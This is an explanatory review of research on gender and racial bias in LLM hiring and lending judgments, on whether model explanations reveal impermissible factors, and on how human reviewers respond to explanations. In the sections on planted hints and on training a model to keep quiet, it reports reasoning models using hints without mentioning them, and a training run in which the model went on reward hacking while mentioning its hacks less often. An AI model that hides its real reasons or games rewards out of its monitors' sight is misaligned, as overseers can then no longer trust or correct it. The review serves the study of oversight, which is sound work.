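Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, with 12 pairs of names. Women's names raised the score by an average of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. To measure how consistent the difference was, the researchers divided its average by its standard deviation, which gave 0.38 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.3 showed no significant effect. Telling the models to ignore name and gender made no meaningful difference overall, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect.

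By contrast, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found an advantage for men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models then estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men's versions in all ten combinations of model and role. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference averaged $899.

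These results may conflict less than they seem to, because one study measured suitability scores and the other measured salaries. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models both kinds of question about the same 120 résumés. Women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with identical résumés, yet most of the models offered them less pay. The pay gap averaged under 3 cents in the dollar across industries. Auditors who checked only hiring would have reached the opposite conclusion from those who checked only pay about which sex was at a disadvantage.

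The studies also differ in what they change. Hoffstedde and colleagues changed only the given name. Keita and colleagues also changed the wording, using terms like "decisive" and "technical lead" in the men's résumés and "empathetic" and "people manager" in the women's. When they tested the two changes separately in a sample of 300 résumés, the masculine wording raised the salary estimate in every model and role. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only half of those cases, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Real men and women do describe themselves differently, so the combined gap is realistic, but a model that responds to "technical lead" isn't necessarily responding to gender.

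The wording of a job advertisement can also affect a model's recommendations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave six small open models job postings written in different styles. Competitive, dominance-oriented language lowered the recommendation scores of female candidates, and cooperative language partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The effect was much larger for race (0.65 to 0.76) than for gender (0.31), on a scale where 0 means that two sets of scores overlap completely and 1 means that they don't overlap at all. The prompts stated the candidate's gender or race outright, which most résumés don't.

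Some studies use real applications instead of pairs. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, had models score about 10,000 applications after removing names and other personal details. For each general-purpose model, they divided the rate of high scores in the lowest-scoring racial group by the rate in the highest. The ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, and US regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. With GPT-4o, 77% of Asian applicants scored above the cut-off, against 66% of Black and 59% of Native American applicants. But real applicants also differ in experience and in the jobs they apply for, so these gaps aren't comparable with those from a test in which only the name changes. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model outperformed the general-purpose models in the comparison.

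A common explanation for the bias in favour of women is that developers overcorrected when they trained models to avoid discrimination. Karvonen and Marks tested whether language about diversity on Meta's careers page had caused the bias, but the bias persisted at a similar size after they deleted those phrases. Overcorrection during training remains possible, but this result doesn't confirm it.

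Asking a model to explain its decision can change the decision. When Gerszberg and colleagues told models to give a reason, the models became 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, and their bias didn't consistently shrink. If an employer tests a model without explanations and then turns them on, the model may therefore reject more candidates than it did in testing.

Explanations can differ between groups without revealing the cause. Keita and colleagues found that the models described women's versions of the résumés with more words for warmth and fewer for agency than men's. Most of this difference came from wording already in the résumés. A reviewer who read that an applicant was "supportive" could not know that the models tended to use different adjectives for the same career under a man's name.

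### Planted hints

In hiring tests, nobody knows in advance whether a name will affect a decision. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a hint that reliably changes answers, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If a model switches to C after seeing the note, a faithful explanation should mention the note.

Many researchers have run this test on *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often models mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

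These rates are low but well above zero, and reasoning models do better than earlier models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) inserted cues into prompts and checked whether the models' reasoning described the cues' influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises the result as a substantial improvement over ordinary models, but notes that the test covered only one kind of hint, which invites the model to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found that reasoning models were generally more faithful. It used naturally worded questions with no planted hints, and still found systematic biases that the reasoning never mentioned.

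*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This has some merit, because no explanation lists every influence, and the steps a model writes down may still have contributed to its answer. But if a model accurately reports four reasons for rejecting April and omits the fifth, her race, Herbert will approve a decision he ought to reject. *Lie to Me* describes research that uses a separate term, *monitorability*, for this problem. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors.

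### Training a model to keep quiet

An employer who finds that a model's reasoning refers to race might try to train the model not to consider it. Google's experience suggests that this training could stop the model from mentioning race while race still affects its decisions.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning a high score without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures:

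| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 of them silent, would have become 1,260 by the end, about 459 of them silent. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably made the model discuss its hacks less often, and Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

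Applying this to hiring takes some extrapolation, because the run involved shortcuts in training tasks, not judgments about people. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. If a developer punishes a model for writing that an applicant is Black, the model can avoid the punishment by ignoring race or by not mentioning it, and not mentioning it may be easier to learn. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning.

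### When the bad reason does appear

The same run also provides some of the best evidence that stated reasoning can be useful. Before the penalty took effect, the model openly discussed nearly nine in ten of its hacks. A person reading that reasoning would have caught most of them while the developers could still have changed the training.

Whether a model's explanation reveals an impermissible reason seems to depend partly on whether the model needs written reasoning to reach its answer. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. In a long calculation, each step depends on the one before, so an improper step is hard to leave out. But Karvonen and Marks suggest that in résumé screening, a model can reach a yes or no without written steps and then produce a plausible justification, so race can affect the decision without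 appearing in the explanation.

Whether a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, so the model has to argue against it, while a helpful hint fits that reasoning and goes unmentioned. A model is unlikely to argue against an applicant's name in this way, because a name isn't a claim about whether the applicant can do the job.

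Stated reasoning is most likely to expose an impermissible consideration when the task is hard enough to need written steps, the consideration is one of those steps, and nobody has trained the model to hide it. Résumé screening usually isn't hard enough to need written steps. The evidence is also ageing. The newest model in these résumé tests is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Hoffstedde and colleagues measured its scores without checking whether its stated reasons mentioned gender. Later models may disclose more, or they may be better able to control what they disclose.

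Herbert would do better to run the paired test himself than to read the paragraph more carefully. He could submit April's application 100 times under her own name and 100 times under a White man's for about $2, based on the roughly $10.50 per 1,000 assessments that Anzenberg and colleagues paid with GPT-4o. If the second version did clearly better, he would have a reason to set the recommendation aside, regardless of the explanation. He would also have to vary the proxies in her application and decide which changes altered her qualifications as well as her apparent race.

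## Experiments on reviewers who see explanations

An explanation that faithfully names an impermissible factor corrects nothing until a reviewer acts on it. To find out whether people do, researchers give everyone in an experiment recommendations from a biased algorithm but show explanations to only some of them. They then measure one or more of three things:

- whether people call the system unfair
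- how often they override it
- whether the final decisions are fairer

A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. Nadia's reviewer might see ethnicity on the chart, call the algorithm biased and refuse her anyway because of her debts. A reviewer angrier about the bias might approve every second applicant from group B, including people who can't repay.

"Fairer" also means different things in different experiments. Some use demographic parity, while others compare how often reviewers make mistakes about each group.

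### Calling a system unfair

Early work measured only opinions. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) recruited 160 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each one information about six criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants guessed whether a defendant would reoffend, saw an algorithm's prediction with an explanation, and then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly.

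For two of the six defendants, the prediction would have changed if their race had been different. A quarter of the participants got an explanation that stated this outright, for example that the algorithm would have predicted no further crime if the defendant had been Caucasian. The others saw the weight of each attribute, the reoffending rates of people with each attribute, or the outcomes of similar past cases.

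People gave lower fairness ratings to predictions that depended on race. Explanations of the individual case exposed this problem better than explanations of the model in general. But stating outright that a prediction depended on race lowered ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. A third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime. A few people who saw a version of the algorithm with most of the racial bias removed complained that ignoring race might not "accurately reflect the reality".

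Robbins's courtroom example depends on the judge recognising skin colour as a bad reason. A real judge can go by the law, but many members of the public evidently wouldn't object even when shown the plainest case of an impermissible factor.

### Noticing the bias and following it

Biased advice can influence people strongly even without an explanation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with or without help from a simulated AI. With no AI, or with one that had no racial preferences, they chose White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group up to 90% of the time.

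Goyal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people resist impermissible considerations in algorithmic decisions. They asked 350 Americans to predict whether loan applicants on the lending site Prosper would repay on time. The applications listed the size and purpose of the loan and the borrower's occupation, employment status and state. The researchers added an invented gender for some participants and an invented university for the rest. Women's colleges served as the proxy for gender.

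In the invented data, 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time, and the algorithm learned to rate women lower. Each participant judged ten applications, five from men and five from women. The algorithm predicted on-time repayment for three of the men and two of the women, a female-to-male ratio of 0.67. A bar chart showed 206 of the participants how much each detail had counted for or against the borrower.

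After the first ten applications, the researchers warned all participants that the algorithm was biased, because its ratio fell below the US regulators' threshold of 0.8. They also showed some participants which universities had mostly female students. All participants then judged ten more applications.

The table shows how each step changed three measures. The fairness rating runs from 1 to 5, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

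| What the researchers added | Source of bias | Fairness rating | Women predicted to repay | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Gender | −0.89* | −13 points* | −0.13* |
| Explanation | University | +0.11 | −7 points* | −0.10* |
| Warning of bias, no explanation | Gender | −0.29 | +6 points | +0.09 |
| Warning of bias, no explanation | University | −0.21 | +3 points | +0.04 |
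| Warning and list of women's colleges, no explanation | University | −0.42* | +8 points | +0.06 |
| Warning of bias, with explanation | Gender | −0.01 | +8 points* | +0.09 |
| Warning of bias, with explanation | University | −0.43* | +7 points* | +0.10* |
| Warning and list of women's colleges, with explanation | University | −0.66* | +10 points* | +0.16* |

People were much more likely to call the algorithm unfair when the chart listed gender, but they still accepted fewer women than people who saw no chart. People whose chart listed university also accepted fewer women, without noticing anything wrong.

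The participants' comments suggest how this happened. Without a chart, people judged universities by their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With a chart, some adopted the algorithm's assessment and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Even after the warning, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

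The experiment may exaggerate how readily people follow a biased algorithm, because it counted a "neutral" answer as agreement. Many participants who recognised the bias against women's colleges either chose "neutral" or agreed with the algorithm anyway. A lender who looked only at accuracy would also have wrongly concluded that the explanations worked. Explanations raised accuracy by 4 points when the algorithm used gender and 2 points when it used university, but women in the invented data repaid less often, so rejecting more of them tended to improve the score.

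### Telling people about the proxy

Knowing which universities were women's colleges helped people recognize the algorithm's bias. One participant who hadn't received the list suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college, but didn't know how to find discrimination in the charts. People who received the list without a chart rated the algorithm as less fair, but their decisions didn't become significantly fairer. They knew that the algorithm was biased but not how much the bias had affected the application they were reviewing.

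The combination of chart, warning and list had the largest effect, raising the ratio by 0.16, but this mostly undid the harm that the chart had caused. Goyal and colleagues also compared people who had both a chart and a warning with people who had neither. Those with both were better at recognising the bias but no better at correcting it, as the ratios differed by at most 0.03 and none of the differences was significant.

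Even the improvement after the warning is hard to interpret, because everyone received some warning between the two rounds, leaving no unwarned group for comparison. The warning also mentioned the 0.8 threshold, so participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

A bank would find it difficult to provide the same information, because Goyal and colleagues had built the proxy themselves and knew exactly which colleges it involved. Some participants still had trouble remembering which colleges were which, and a real algorithm might combine dozens of weaker proxies. Participants who generally trusted AI more were less likely to notice the bias through university.

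### When following the bias pays

*The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, by Wang, Liang and Yin, reports an experiment in which participants could see race. The analysis covers 459 people who acted as travel agents and bid for one-night rentals in New York. Each host had a secret minimum price, the listing's real price on Airbnb, and a bid below it lost the deal. A successful bid earned the participant half the difference between the bid and the client's budget, so the best strategy was to guess the minimum and bid just above it.

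Four groups saw an algorithm's prediction of the host's price, and a fifth group bid without help. Two of the four groups saw predictions from a highly biased algorithm, which predicted lower prices for Black hosts. The other two saw predictions from an algorithm that the researchers had trained to be much less biased. For each algorithm, one of the two groups also saw every detail of the listing coloured by its SHAP value. With the highly biased algorithm, the colours showed that the host being Black had lowered the predicted price by a relatively large amount.

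Wang and colleagues measured discrimination by expressing each bid as a share of the client's budget and subtracting the average for White hosts from the average for Black hosts. The median difference was −0.011 without explanations and −0.023 with them. Participants also bid on two very similar listings in a row, one from a Black host and one from a White host. The median difference between these two bids was 0 without explanations and −0.036 with them, about $7 on a $200 budget. Both effects of explanations were statistically significant.

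The researchers suggest that explanations made the bias look like a real pattern in the data. The payments probably encouraged this. Among comparable listings, Black hosts charged an average of $135 and White hosts $162, so a participant who learned from the colours that race predicted price could earn more by using it. A loan officer whose bonus depends on avoiding defaults could likewise have a reason to adopt an impermissible consideration that an explanation reveals.

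The experiment also measured how strongly the algorithm influenced each bid:

influence = (bid − average bid without AI) / (AI's price − average bid without AI)

If people without the algorithm bid $120 on average and the algorithm predicts $100, its influence on a bid of $110 is 0.5. When the highly biased algorithm's price was below the unaided average, it had more influence on bids for Black hosts than for White hosts, with a median difference of 0.09. There was almost no difference with the less biased algorithm. Explanations seemed to widen the gap between Black and White hosts, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.061).

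In Wang and colleagues' experiment, participants' bids tended to be less biased than the algorithm's predictions. Goyal and colleagues also found that people made fairer decisions than the algorithm alone. When Wang and colleagues took the algorithm away for another ten bids, the groups no longer differed. But participants had used it for only ten bids and hadn't yet learned which bids had succeeded, so the result doesn't rule out lasting effects on someone who uses a biased system every day.

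Clinicians had trouble with biased models too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. It fell by 11.3 points with a biased model and by 9.1 points when they also saw an explanation of that model. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance. The explanations were heat maps, so clinicians had to infer the model's bias from a highlighted region.

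### More overrides, no better aim

A reviewer who overrides a biased algorithm more often may correct more mistakes, introduce more mistakes, or both. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) reports an experiment that distinguishes these possibilities.

In one experiment, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning a bonus of 5 pence for each correct answer. An AI recommended an answer for every biography and was wrong about six. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors, so all six mistakes followed a gender stereotype.

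A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. Another third also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw the recommendations with highlighted words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious words like "dance" and "engineering". The highlights came from two real models trained on different vocabularies. Both models made the same recommendations for these 14 biographies, so the groups differed only in the explanations.

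The gendered highlights made the AI seem much less fair. Participants rated its fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for the job-related highlights, and they overrode it more often. But they weren't significantly more accurate:

| Highlighted words | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Job-related | 56.9% |
| Gendered | 58.0% |

People who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it fairest overrode 31%. As fairness ratings fell in the gendered condition, good and bad overrides rose at about the same rate. Fairness ratings therefore predicted how many recommendations a person would reject, but not whether they would reject the right ones.

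The final decisions nevertheless became more equal. Without explanations, participants wrongly labelled 41% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 22% of the men. With the gendered highlights, this gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 10.

An invented example shows how a gap can shrink without anyone getting better at the task. Suppose an AI labels 20 women as teachers, and ten of them are really professors. A reviewer who overrides six of the labels at random will, on average, correct three mistakes and make three new ones. That leaves seven professors labelled as teachers and three teachers labelled as professors, for a total of ten mistakes. If the reviewer overrides 12 labels at random, an average of four professors and six teachers end up mislabelled. The total is still ten, but fewer of the mistakes affect professors.

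In the experiment, the gap shrank partly because participants wrongly labelled more male professors as teachers. An employer who wants men and women to bear mistakes equally might welcome this, but a man who loses an opportunity because a reviewer distrusted the AI in general has a fair complaint.

The improvement also depended on the AI's mistakes following stereotypes. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that using a protected characteristic can make a model fairer, for example by correcting for bias elsewhere in the data. If reviewers reject such a model's recommendations because the explanation mentions gender, they could widen the gap.

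The job-related highlights had a more worrying effect. They accompanied the same stereotyped mistakes, yet participants corrected fewer of the mistakes about men than participants without explanations did, and the gaps between men and women grew. The highlights correctly showed the words this model had used, but they gave people respectable reasons for biased recommendations, as "neighbourhood: +0.5" does for Nadia's refusal.

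### Why seeing the factor is not enough

When explanations showed gender, people overrode the algorithm more in the experiment with biographies and accepted fewer women in the experiment with loans. A plausible reason for the difference is what else the explanations showed. The gendered highlights in the biographies contained no good reason for calling someone a teacher, so the recommendation looked silly. In the loan charts, gender was one bar among several, and most of the others looked sensible. In both experiments, seeing a protected attribute raised or lowered how often people overrode the algorithm without helping them override it in the right cases.

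Part of the problem is that the size of an attribution doesn't show whether a feature changed the decision. When Nadia's lender uses ethnicity directly, 0.6 of her 2.6 points come from it. Without it she would score 2.0 and get the loan. Another applicant from group B, who owes one and a half times a year's income, scores 3.6 and would still be refused at 3.0 without ethnicity. Interventional SHAP attributes 0.3 points to ethnicity in both cases. A reviewer who reacts to the word "ethnicity" will treat the two applicants alike, although ethnicity decided the outcome only for Nadia.

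To tell them apart, the reviewer has to work out what the decision would be without the factor. Some participants in the loan experiment tried to do this. One agreed with a prediction of late payment because "the large amount of negatives aside from gender" also supported it. Others included gender or university when they counted the negative bars, even after the researchers had warned them about the bias. For the applicants they were judging, leaving out the biased bar would have made the count favour repayment.

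Reviewers don't have to infer that a factor affected a decision if the explanation states that changing the factor would change the result. Dodge and colleagues used such a statement, and it was the most effective way to expose a decision that depended on race, at least to people who objected to using race. But they measured only fairness ratings, so their experiment doesn't show whether the statement would have led to better decisions.

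Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, did measure decisions, although their counterfactuals never involved race. In their experiment, 559 people each rated 30 real defendants from 0 to 10 on how likely they were to commit another crime before trial. There were six conditions:

- the defendant's profile alone
- the profile and a model's risk score
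- the score with all the features that raised or lowered it, according to SHAP
- the score with only the strongest feature on each side
- the score with three varied counterfactuals
- the score with three counterfactuals that could change only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge

The profile listed the defendant's race, but the model didn't use it, so no explanation could mention it. If the model made more mistakes about Black defendants, the difference had to come from other factors, such as prior convictions.

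None of the explanations significantly reduced the racial gap in participants' false alarms, compared with the score alone. Participants followed the model more when it was more accurate for the 30 defendants they saw, but they didn't follow it less when it was less fair. Only the group that saw every feature could tell how fair the model had been, and even they didn't adjust how much they relied on it.

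Explanations didn't improve overall accuracy either. With the score alone, people closed 56% of the gap between unaided participants' performance and the model's, compared with between 38% and 54% with explanations.

Participants did try to correct for racism. On average, they lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for White ones. The difference was 0.15 points when they saw only the score and 0.59 when they saw the more varied counterfactuals. One participant assumed from the start that the algorithm would be racist and so "tended to downgrade its risk scores of African-American subjects". A reviewer could apply such a general discount without reading any explanations, and it doesn't distinguish a Black defendant whose score is too high from one whose score is about right.

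People who saw the varied counterfactuals made better predictions than people who saw only the score when the model had predicted a defendant's outcome wrongly. This is the closest any of these experiments came to showing that explanations help people tell when a model is wrong. But the same group did no better overall, so their predictions about the other defendants may have been worse.

### A parole study that reports less bias

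Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) reach a much more hopeful conclusion in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to people whose criminal records came from the same Florida data. Half of the participants were Black and half White, with equal numbers of men and women. Each participant made decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in varying order. The chart showed how biased the AI was, against whom, and which features contributed to the bias.

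For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and White candidates, and between decisions about men and women. They ignored the direction of the difference, so a participant who was 25 points more accurate about White candidates had the same gap as one who was 25 points more accurate about Black candidates. These gaps shrank by more than half between the first condition and the third, and Daish and colleagues attribute the reduction to the fairness explanations.

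Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the explanations. This is a problem because chance tends to produce larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. If someone tosses two fair coins four times each, their shares of heads will often differ. With 16 tosses each, the shares will usually be closer.

Participants were right about 60% of the time in every condition. Imagine someone with no bias at all, who has a 60% chance of being right about any candidate. Working alone, this person judges four Black and four White candidates. The number of correct decisions about each group follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances for the gap between the groups:

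| Gap in accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 28.0% |
| 25 points | 44.2% |
| 50 points | 21.3% |
| 75 points | 5.8% |
| 100 points | 0.7% |

The average is 0.442 × 25 + 0.213 × 50 + 0.058 × 75 + 0.007 × 100, or about 27 points. An unbiased person would therefore appear to have a considerable bias. For larger numbers of decisions, a good approximation is:

average gap ≈ √(4*p*(1 − *p*) / π*m*)

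Here *p* is the chance of being right and *m* is the number of decisions about each group. Quadrupling the number of decisions halves the gap. The next table compares the exact results of the calculation with what the study observed.

| Condition | Decisions about each group | Gap from chance alone | Observed gap by sex | Observed gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.7 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
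| With AI | 8 | 19.2 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| With AI and fairness explanation | 16 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

The gaps fall almost exactly as they would if nobody were biased and the explanations had no effect. They are slightly below the chance figures throughout, as expected, because anyone who leans towards one answer will have a smaller gap than the calculation assumes. For example, half of the candidates in each group had reoffended, so a person who denied parole to everyone would be right about half of each group and have a gap of zero.

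The same pattern appears in how often participants denied parole. If unbiased people denied parole to half of the candidates, the average gap between the racial groups would be 27.3, 19.6 and 14.0 points in the three conditions. The observed gaps were 27.1, 18.8 and 14.4 points.

Daish and colleagues considered the unequal numbers. They report that before the study they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats an experiment many times with artificial data, and found that the variability from their design was not significant. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. A simulation of average accuracy would show no problem, because more decisions don't raise or lower the average, but a simulation of the size of gaps, regardless of direction, should show a large one.

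Other results fit the simpler account. The charts concerned only ethnic bias, yet the gap between men and women shrank by about as much as the racial gap. Much of the reduction had already appeared when participants saw the AI's recommendations without charts. Those recommendations were right only half the time, so they gave participants no useful information. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without the charts and 56.6% with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

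The study also reports that participants became better at choosing whom to deny parole. On average, 45% of a person's denials were correct when they worked alone and 63% were correct with the explanations, while overall accuracy stayed at 60%. But the 45% figure is suspiciously low. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who is right more than half the time overall must also be right in more than half of their denials, provided they deny anyone. In a set of eight, a few people who denied parole to almost nobody could have lowered the average.

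None of this proves that fairness explanations don't work. The researchers could check with their existing data by randomly drawing a balanced set of eight decisions from each participant's 16 and 32 and comparing those with the eight the participant made alone. The other experiments on decisions avoid the problem because they gave people the same number of cases with and without explanations.

Even a positive result would not show that explanations let people reject biased recommendations. The researchers generated the charts with random numbers and paired high and low bias equally with good and bad recommendations, so a participant who read every chart correctly would have learned nothing about which recommendations to reject. If the charts made people fairer, they must have worked as a reminder to be careful, and a sentence at the top of the screen might do that just as well. The charts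 also lowered the system's average usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

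## Review in real time by professionals

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who judged fewer than sixty cases each, and many of the recommendations they saw were faulty. A loan officer might review a thousand recommendations of which only a few are unfair, while a manager tracks how long each one takes. Explanations would have to help the officer find the unfair recommendations without slowing down the review of the others.

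### Telling unfair recommendations from fair ones

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing this work with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed to describe how people decide whether they have heard a faint tone. In a review, the signal is an unfair recommendation, and the reviewer either objects to it or lets it stand. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 recommendations are unfair and that one reviewer produces these results:

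| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unfair recommendations | 14 | 6 |
| 980 fair recommendations | 98 | 882 |

The *hit rate*, *H*, is the share of unfair recommendations that the reviewer objects to, here 70%. The *false-alarm rate*, *F*, is the share of fair recommendations that the reviewer objects to, here 10%. The reviewer is therefore seven times as likely to object to an unfair recommendation as to a fair one. Only 14 of the 112 objections (12.5%) are right because fair recommendations far outnumber unfair ones, not because the reviewer has poor judgment.

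The theory assumes that every recommendation arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the reviewer objects when the suspicion passes a threshold. Unfair recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. If both follow bell curves of the same width, two numbers describe the reviewer:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.7) is about 0.52 and *z*(0.1) is about −1.28. The *sensitivity*, *d*′, is the distance between the two curves. It is about 1.81 for this reviewer, and would be 0 for someone who couldn't tell fair from unfair. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves. It is about 0.38 here, and rises as the reviewer demands more evidence before objecting.

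Langer and colleagues point out that none of this can be calculated without a standard of fairness. When Nadia's lender used ethnicity directly, it refused both Nadia and an applicant with larger debts who would have been refused anyway. A reviewer who objects to both refusals has two hits if a refusal is unfair whenever ethnicity affects the score, but one hit and one false alarm if it is unfair only when ethnicity changes the result.

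To measure its reviewers' hit rate, an organisation would have to know which recommendations were unfair. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest studies in which reviewers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice problematic outputs. A checklist would be cheaper, but it could confirm that a reviewer had received training without showing that it worked. Because real faults are rare, researchers would probably have to plant them, and they would need many, since catching 14 out of 20 is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

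### What an explanation could change

An explanation doesn't change how many of the 1,000 recommendations are unfair, unless a developer uses it to repair the system. It can raise the reviewer's sensitivity by exposing a difference between fair and unfair recommendations, or it can shift the criterion by making the reviewer more or less suspicious of everything. Either change could raise the number of unfair recommendations caught from 14 to 17, but at very different costs:

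| | Unfair, caught | Fair, wrongly stopped | Objections that are right | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 14 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 12.5% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| More suspicious | 17 of 20 | 216 of 980 | 7.3% | 1.81 | −0.13 |
| More sensitive | 17 of 20 | 36 of 980 | 32% | 2.83 | 0.38 |

Counting only the catches would make the two improvements look equally good. The experiment with biographies of professors and teachers seems to match the second row, because highlighting gendered words raised good and bad overrides at about the same rate. An explanation can also lower sensitivity by giving respectable-looking reasons for unfair refusals, so that they arouse less suspicion and are harder to tell from fair ones.

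Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both quantities, though not for unfairness. They showed 290 people 16-word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants had no help. Others saw an AI's answer, which was right 70% of the time, and some of these also saw an explanation. Another group got tools for exploring the evidence but no answer.

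Sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups. But the criterion for saying that a theme was present was 0.19 lower among people who saw the AI's answer than among people who had no help, and 0.34 lower among those who also saw an explanation. It was nearly unchanged among people who had only the tools. Accuracy was about the same in every group, so an evaluation based on accuracy would not have detected the shift.

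A hit in this experiment was a correctly identified theme, so the lower criterion resembles a benefits official needing less evidence to conclude that a claim is fraudulent. It doesn't mean that people objected to the AI more readily. Benk and Miller add that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but not the criterion. This is weak evidence about professionals, since the participants were lay people who varied in how much they knew about word puzzles.

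### Time, workload, rare faults and the cost of objecting

Having less time mainly lowers sensitivity, because the reviewer takes in less of the case and the explanation. If haste reduced *d*′ from 1.81 to 1 without changing the criterion, the reviewer would catch 11 unfair recommendations instead of 14 and wrongly stop 186 fair ones instead of 98. More time doesn't guarantee higher sensitivity. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence themselves took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, against 28.9 seconds for people who just saw the AI's answer, and were no more accurate overall. The people who explored the evidence did show the largest gain in sensitivity between the practice round and the test, so the extra effort may help over more than twenty puzzles.

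Objections also create work. If each takes ten minutes to follow up, the original 112 objections take nearly 19 hours, or 80 minutes for every unfair recommendation caught. The more suspicious reviewer in the table needs 137 minutes per catch, and the more sensitive one needs 31. A reviewer with limited time therefore has a reason to raise the criterion for objecting, whatever the explanations show.

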